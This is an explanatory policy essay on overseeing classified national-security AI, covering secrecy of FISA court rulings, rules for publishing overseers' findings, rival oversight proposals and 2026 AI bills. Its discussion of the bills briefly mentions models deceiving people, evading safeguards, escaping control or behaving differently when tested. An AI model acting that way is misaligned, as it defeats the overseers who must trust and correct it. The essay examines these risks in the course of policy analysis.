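Some of the secrecy in the courts' statistics for 2024 was unnecessary, or at least short-lived. The executive branch at first classified the number of Section 702 requests and the number still pending, although the 2023 count was public. Perhaps the 2024 count would have revealed the new request for drug-trade surveillance before officials were ready to announce it. When the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts restored the numbers in June 2025, it also added legally required information on the court's use of its contempt powers,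 which the first version had left out.

The security case for keeping all of the March 2026 ruling secret is weak. The public already knows how the FBI's first filter worked, including its drop-down menu. Officials could probably release many passages of a ruling that applies the same rule to a second filter. The NSA and CIA tools may be more sensitive, but redactions could cover those. Outsiders cannot know what else the ruling contains, so an adviser quoted in Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026) went too far in calling covering up wrongdoing the "only reason" for the silence.

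Legal reasoning, yearly totals and rule violations seem safe to publish in most cases. Agencies have much stronger reasons to hide targets, techniques and the specific conditions in which a model fails.

### Comparing the possible rules

Congress could require an overseer of classified AI to publish its findings in several ways, and an agency could try to defeat each one.

| Rule | What the public would learn | How an agency could defeat it |
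|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | The overseer's findings by a known date | Miss the deadline, if nothing happens when it does |
| Publication unless a named official objects | Everything that nobody has specifically defended as secret | Object to almost every line |
| Numbers in ranges | The rough size of a program and its errors | Choose ranges too wide to show changes |
| List of uses by category | Whether AI helps choose targets or build watchlists | Use vague categories |
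| Incident counts | How often serious failures happen | Record fewer incidents |
| Whistleblower routes | Problems missing from official reports | Delay the complaint or punish the person |

A fixed deadline should start on a date that outsiders can check, such as the day a judge signs a ruling or an overseer finishes a report. Missing the deadline also needs to have a consequence. De Mooy suggests that a missed report could trigger a notice to Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures could make the program expire unless Congress renews it. A notice is simple to impose but can be easily ignored, as Cotton and Warner's letter was. Expiry would put more pressure on the agency, but Congress may be unwilling to end a valuable program over a late report. A compromise would be to bar an agency from expanding a system while a report on it is overdue.

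The rule on objections would do more, because information would be published unless someone objected. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* describes a version of this rule in the House of Representatives. The House intelligence committee can vote to release classified information if it finds that this would serve the public interest. The president then has five days to object in writing, with reasons. If the president objects, the committee can ask the full House to decide.

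The committee used this rule in 2018 to release a Republican memo that accused the FBI of abuses in its surveillance of Carter Page, although the FBI warned that the memo omitted important facts. President Trump allowed its release without changes but objected to the Democrats' reply, which came out about three weeks later with redactions. The rule got secret information to the public quickly, but partisan control over what to release, and in what order, made the result misleading for a time.

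An overseer with members from both parties could use the rule more fairly. It would send the agency a draft and allow perhaps 30 days for objections, since five days is too short for a technical report. A named official would mark each passage that should stay secret, give a reason for each and sign. The overseer would publish the rest. The agency would have less to mark if the overseer put the secret details in a separate annex. An official could still object to everything, so the overseer should publish the number of objections and send the disputed passages, with the official's reasons, to the intelligence committees.

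Congress would have to write this rule into law, because an overseer in the executive branch cannot normally publish classified material on its own authority. The president might still claim a constitutional right to block a passage. But under this rule someone would have to make that claim openly, whereas nobody has had to defend the delay with the March ruling.

An overseer can publish ranges when an agency considers exact numbers too revealing. The 2015 law already lets communications companies report the surveillance orders they receive in bands, such as 0 to 499. The width of the bands determines which changes the public can see. FBI searches for Americans rose from 5,518 in one year to 7,413 in a later one, an increase that would be visible in bands of 1,000 but not in bands of 10,000. The overseer should also check how the agency counts before publishing anything, given what the FBI's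 numbers left out.

An overseer could publish a list of uses by category, which would fill a gap because the 2024 framework did not require public inventories. Wyden asked several leading AI companies whether agencies could use their products to analyze bulk data about Americans. None of them denied it, but their answers did not cover how agencies actually use the products. The list could include entries such as "proposes military targets" and "recommends people for watchlists", and give the number of systems in each as a range. The 2024 framework publicly described many such uses, so confirming a broad category would usually reveal little. If a single system's existence is secret, the overseer could include it in a larger category.

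An agency needs to define what counts as an incident before one happens. It could report how many times it suspended a system, found that a system had flagged the wrong person, or discovered that a system had run without the required logs. For military systems, it could count strikes that killed civilians after AI had proposed or helped to confirm the target. A strike such as the one in Minab would be counted once investigators established AI's role. A separate count of open cases would prevent an agency from hiding such a strike by never finishing the inquiry.

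If an agency is judged by its incident count, its managers have a reason to discourage reports. The overseer should therefore publish its own estimate, based on a sample of records, beside the agency's count. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and committees of serious AI incidents reported to it. That would help Congress respond, but it would not by itself make any information public.

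Whistleblowers can report what the statistics leave out. After the 2019 complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine, Congress strengthened the process for taking complaints through inspectors general to the intelligence committees, but a complaint can remain secret indefinitely once it gets there. An overseer of classified AI could accept complaints directly from agency staff and from engineers at the companies that supply the models, check them against the logs, and publish confirmed findings under the objection rule. It would have to leave out details that could identify the source. On a small project, that may mean waiting to combine several complaints into one report.

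## How do the proposed overseers of classified AI compare?

Most proposals for overseeing classified AI would create an overseer who can investigate and advise but cannot stop anything. A judge who had to approve each high-risk use could block it, but might be among the last to learn that an approved system had changed. The main AI bills now before Congress would add little oversight, because they regulate the companies that build advanced models, not the agencies that use them in secret.

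### A board for all national security AI

In March 2024, the White House budget office set rules for federal AI, including notice to people affected by the AI's decisions, but exempted national security systems. *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, which Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center co-wrote for Just Security that spring, proposes an outside overseer to fill the gap. Congress could widen the remit of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) or create a similar body.

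The PCLOB's counterterrorism remit already covers many national security uses of AI, but the article gives examples of uses that the remit might not cover. Agencies could use AI against racial justice protesters in the name of protecting federal monuments, or in counterintelligence programs that target Chinese Americans. The article also argues that internal civil liberties offices are not enough, because agency leaders too often sideline them.

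Widening the board's remit alone would be the cheapest option, but the board could not keep up. Its 2023 budget was $12.3 million, while the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general had $214.9 million to oversee one department. Every member except the chair works part-time, for a daily rate and a limited number of days a year. Between its creation in 2007 and spring 2024, the board published eight reports on counterterrorism programs and four follow-ups.

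The article therefore asks for much more than a wider remit:

- full-time members, with machine learning among the qualifications for the job
- technical staff on competitive salaries, and a committee of outside experts
- access to training data, test results and the models themselves
- notice from a senior official in each agency of every existing or proposed system
- authority to review a system throughout its life, starting with the decision to use it
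- a duty to seek declassification of its reports

If the need for a system did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, the board could recommend that the agency stop using it, but the agency could refuse.

The proposal was written before President Trump removed three PCLOB members in January 2025, and it discusses independence from agency pressure but not from presidential pressure. It would also have the board advise on new laws and policies. That is useful, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* it makes a rule against firing the members harder to defend.

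### Deeks's plan for the existing checks

Ashley Deeks doubts that there is a single solution to the double black box. In a 2024 Just Security article, Deeks looks mostly to people who already check secret programs. One suggestion is a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve each operation in writing and to tell the intelligence committees about it and any significant change. If Congress could not agree on a framework, Deeks would have it at least require regular reports, like those it receives on offensive cyber operations.

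Deeks also suggests two new bodies. In the executive branch, officials from several agencies would jointly review high-risk tools, much as they reviewed targeted killings under Presidents Obama and Biden. In Congress, a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a permanent staff would supply expertise that other committees lack. Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink even when officials act in good faith, and that outsiders with different goals are more likely to catch the resulting mistakes.

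Much of this would be fairly easy to set up. But the interagency group would answer to the same president as the agencies that want the tools, and the joint committee would mainly give advice.

### A different role for Congress

Corin Stone of American University argued in Just Security in 2021 that Congress tends to oversee AI the way it oversees satellite purchases, by checking whether a project meets fixed requirements on time and on budget. AI projects often change direction, and some have to fail, so Stone proposed that the congressional committees and agencies agree on measures that track how a tool develops.

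Under this plan, the committees would act more like a company's board of directors. They would hold closed briefings on high-priority AI projects twice a year, organize their staff by subject instead of by agency, and get technical help from a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. If agencies received multiyear AI funding, the committees would review the spending annually and could immediately cut off funding that an agency had misused.

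Stone's main aim is to help intelligence agencies adopt AI faster, and some details of the proposal reflect this. For example, project leaders would talk informally with committee staff twice a year, on the understanding that Congress would not later use what they said to reprimand the agencies. This might make officials more candid about failures, but it would make it awkward for Congress to act on what it heard.

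In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force also called for Congress to conduct "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons through hearings, briefings and letters. It acknowledged that members of Congress and their staff vary in how well they understand AI, according to The Washington Times (2024).

### Approval by a judge

The idea of having a judge approve AI systems comes from the FISA court's role under Section 702, and from the British and Dutch bodies that approve some intelligence operations in advance. None of these three articles proposes it.

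An agency would have to apply to a judge before using AI for a high-risk purpose such as watchlisting. The judge's approval would last up to a year and cover the purpose, the safeguards and a range of acceptable error rates. The judge could appoint an engineer to help. A major change would need a new approval. This process suits a system that searches private messages better than one that proposes military targets.

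### Do the 2026 AI bills cover classified uses?

The proposed overseers of classified AI can be compared only indirectly. In early December 2026, Congress had three main bills on frontier AI, none of them law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

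The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. It imposes duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an agency that built a smaller model for itself would have none.

Most failures of a classified system would fall outside that definition anyway. It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The strike in Minab met the casualty threshold, but the model must also have helped with a cyberweapon or a weapon of mass destruction, acted without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A strike that an officer approved after properly reviewing the target would not count.

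The July bill could limit a future overseer's powers. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), no federal body could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through an order from the secretary of commerce. An overseer of classified AI would need another ground for suspending a frontier model, such as its error rate. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

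Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Schiff had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even internal deployment. Its sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also describes duties for "frontier labs", not intelligence agencies.

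These tests could still help an overseer if an agency built its system on a commercial model. They might show, for example, that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, but they would not show how often the agency's version flags harmless messages or whether the agency may lawfully read those messages. An order blocking the vendor's model might also cut off the agency's access, though perhaps not to a copy already on its classified computers.

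Some other measures deal with military use directly:

- Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would set limits and oversight for AI weapons and surveillance systems, as UPI's *Sen. Schiff introduces bill to restrict Defense Department's use of AI* reports. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the bill might cover a surveillance model there but not the same model at the FBI.
- The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *SAM AI Bill* (2026) lists incidents that the Defense Department should hear about, such as a frontier model deceiving people or evading safeguards. This would inform the department that uses the model, but not an outside overseer.
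- The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard method for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. It also lets the Pentagon create institutes that could test AI systems before deployment, as Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) explains. An overseer could borrow these facilities, as long as it chose the tests.

### One model at three moments

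The table follows the message-screening model from the earlier example before its first use, after a contractor's update doubles the model's false flags, and after the president removes the overseer's members. It assumes that Congress has adopted each proposal and that the agency follows the rules. The first row covers a PCLOB with a full board and a wider remit, but no other changes.

| Proposal | Told before first use? | Told about the update? | Can test the model? | Can stop it? | After removals | What the public hears |
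|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCLOB with a wider remit | Not reliably | Not reliably | Barely | No | Staff finish old projects | A report, perhaps years later |
| New AI board | Yes | Perhaps not | Yes, if Congress funds it | No | Much like the PCLOB | A report, after declassification review |
| Deeks's plan | If it counts as high-risk | If the agency considers the change significant | Executive branch reviewers could | The president can; Congress can by passing a law | Congress continues | Whatever Congress can release |
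| Stone's plan | If it is a high-priority project | At the next briefing | With help from a revived technology office | By withholding money | Congress continues | Very little |
| Approval by a judge | Yes | Yes, if the order requires it | With an appointed engineer | Yes | Judges stay | An opinion, once the executive branch releases it |

Widening the PCLOB's remit would make no difference to the oversight of this model before first use, because the model is meant to detect planned terrorist attacks and the remit already covers counterterrorism. The wider remit would matter if the agency used the same software to look for spies.

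The new board would have the best chance of finding the model's main weakness. Its engineers would see the test results and learn that only about 4% of the flags were right. They could then advise that no one go on a watchlist because of a flag alone, but the agency could ignore the recommendation. A judge could make the same rule a condition of approval. But a judge without an engineer might be satisfied with the agency's true but misleading figure of 99.9% accuracy.

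Under Deeks's plan, the agency could argue that the model was not high-risk because an analyst reads each flagged message before anything else happens. Stone's committees might hear about the model only after months of use, because their briefings are six months apart.

The contractor's update then raises the number of false flags from about 1,000 to about 2,000 a day. Only about 2% of flags are correct, and reading them all takes about 21 analysts instead of 11. The analysts would notice quickly, but whether anyone outside the agency found out would depend on how Congress had worded the rules.

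The Just Security proposal for a new board requires notice of each "existing or proposed" system. An agency could reasonably say that an updated model was the same system and send no new notice. The board would have the authority to review the update but might not know about it. Congress could close this gap by also requiring notice of major changes, or by giving the board access to the log of changes.

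A law modeled on the covert action statute would require notice of significant changes, but the agency would judge which changes were significant. Under Stone's plan, the committees could wait up to six months for a briefing, during which the model would make about 180,000 extra false flags. They would then see the problem only if they had chosen false flags as one of their measures, and Stone's example measures are mostly about how quickly teams deliver and fix software.

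The committees would also have trouble stopping the model. A law that let a committee cut off funding on its own would probably be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can bind the executive branch only by passing a law. But agencies often respect a committee's informal objections because the committee helps set their next budget.

A judge's order could set a maximum rate of false flags and require the agency to return to court if the model exceeded it. The judge could then suspend the update and let the agency go back to the old version. But if the agency failed to report the problem, the judge might not learn of it until the approval came up for renewal. The FISA court learned of the FBI's filter only because government lawyers had noticed it.

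If the president then fired the overseer's members, the PCLOB's staff would again be limited to projects already open. The new board's staff would probably be in the same position, because the proposal gives them no power to act alone. Agencies would still have to send notices about new systems, but nobody could open an investigation in response.

The president could not fire the members of Deeks's joint committee or Stone's intelligence committees. But if the president's party held the majority, its members might not ask difficult questions. Deeks's interagency group would offer no protection from the president's influence, because its members work for the president.

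The judge would also stay in office. However, the president could replace the government lawyers who find violations and report them to the court. The judge could still stop the model but would be less likely to learn of violations that justify doing so.

Under any of these plans, the public would probably never learn that false flags had doubled. The new board would have to seek declassification, but the agency could refuse. A judge's opinion could stay secret for as long as the FISA court's March 2026 ruling has. Stone's briefings would be closed. A yearly count of false flags would reveal the increase, but none of the three articles proposes one.

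### Objections and replies

One objection is that agencies already have plenty of overseers. Stone notes that intelligence agencies and Congress have hundreds of reports, briefings, calls and hearings each year, yet the committees still don't feel well informed. With a new board, the screening model's engineers might have to explain it separately to an inspector general, the board, two committees and a judge. Patel would reply that internal checks fail without outside pressure, because determined agency lawyers can interpret the rules away. But Stone mainly objects to repeated briefings, and very few overseers now run independent tests. If the overseers shared one set of test results, most of the duplication would disappear.

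A new overseer also adds people who could leak secrets. A joint committee might be the riskiest choice, since legislators sometimes have political reasons to reveal them. Deeks points out that some outsiders, such as allies and technology companies, already hold sensitive information and often have legal or political commitments to protect it. Edward Snowden leaked secrets as an NSA contractor, not as an overseer. His case doesn't prove that overseers are safe, but a few inspectors with clearances would add little to the number of people who build, maintain and use a large system.

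Delay is a more serious concern. Stone warned in 2021 that China and other adversaries were "at our doorstep". Mintz's *AI Washington Report July 2026 Edition* (2026) notes that the June 2026 presidential memorandum speeds up military adoption of AI. Advocates of oversight reply that fast adoption is of little use if the tools do not work. Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told senators there was "scant publicly available evidence" that many national security AI tools were effective. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Congress that rapid deployment may itself undermine national security. Agencies may have better evidence that they cannot publish, but an overseer with access could check it.

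For the screening model, the harm from delay depends on the stage. During a three-month inspection before first use, the agency could miss a real plot, so it would need an emergency route like the Dutch one. After an update, engineers could repeat a fixed set of tests in days. If the agency skipped those tests and the update was faulty, it would lose the full-time work of about ten analysts for as long as that version ran.

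Critics of surveillance worry instead that a weak overseer makes a bad system look respectable. Officials could say that an independent board had reviewed the screening model when the board's only technologist had merely read the agency's own test report. The Just Security article concedes that the PCLOB has sometimes disappointed, for example with a weak report on Executive Order 12333, but argues that the board has mostly made secret programs more open. That defense is fair for the board's work on phone records, where the main questions were about law and results, but less convincing for an AI model that the board cannot test.

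The board did seek outside advice, including at the 2024 forum where Bogen spoke. The AI industry now offers help too. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) announces an initiative to give government institutions tools, training and expertise. Overseers with no experience of testing models could learn a lot from it. But if OpenAI had supplied the screening model, they would be relying on the vendor to teach them how to find mistakes in its own model.

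An overseer can reduce the risk of false reassurance by describing its work precisely. In its report on the screening model, it should state whether inspectors ran their own tests, which version they tested and what the agency withheld from them. If the inspectors could not measure the false flags, they should not call the model accurate.
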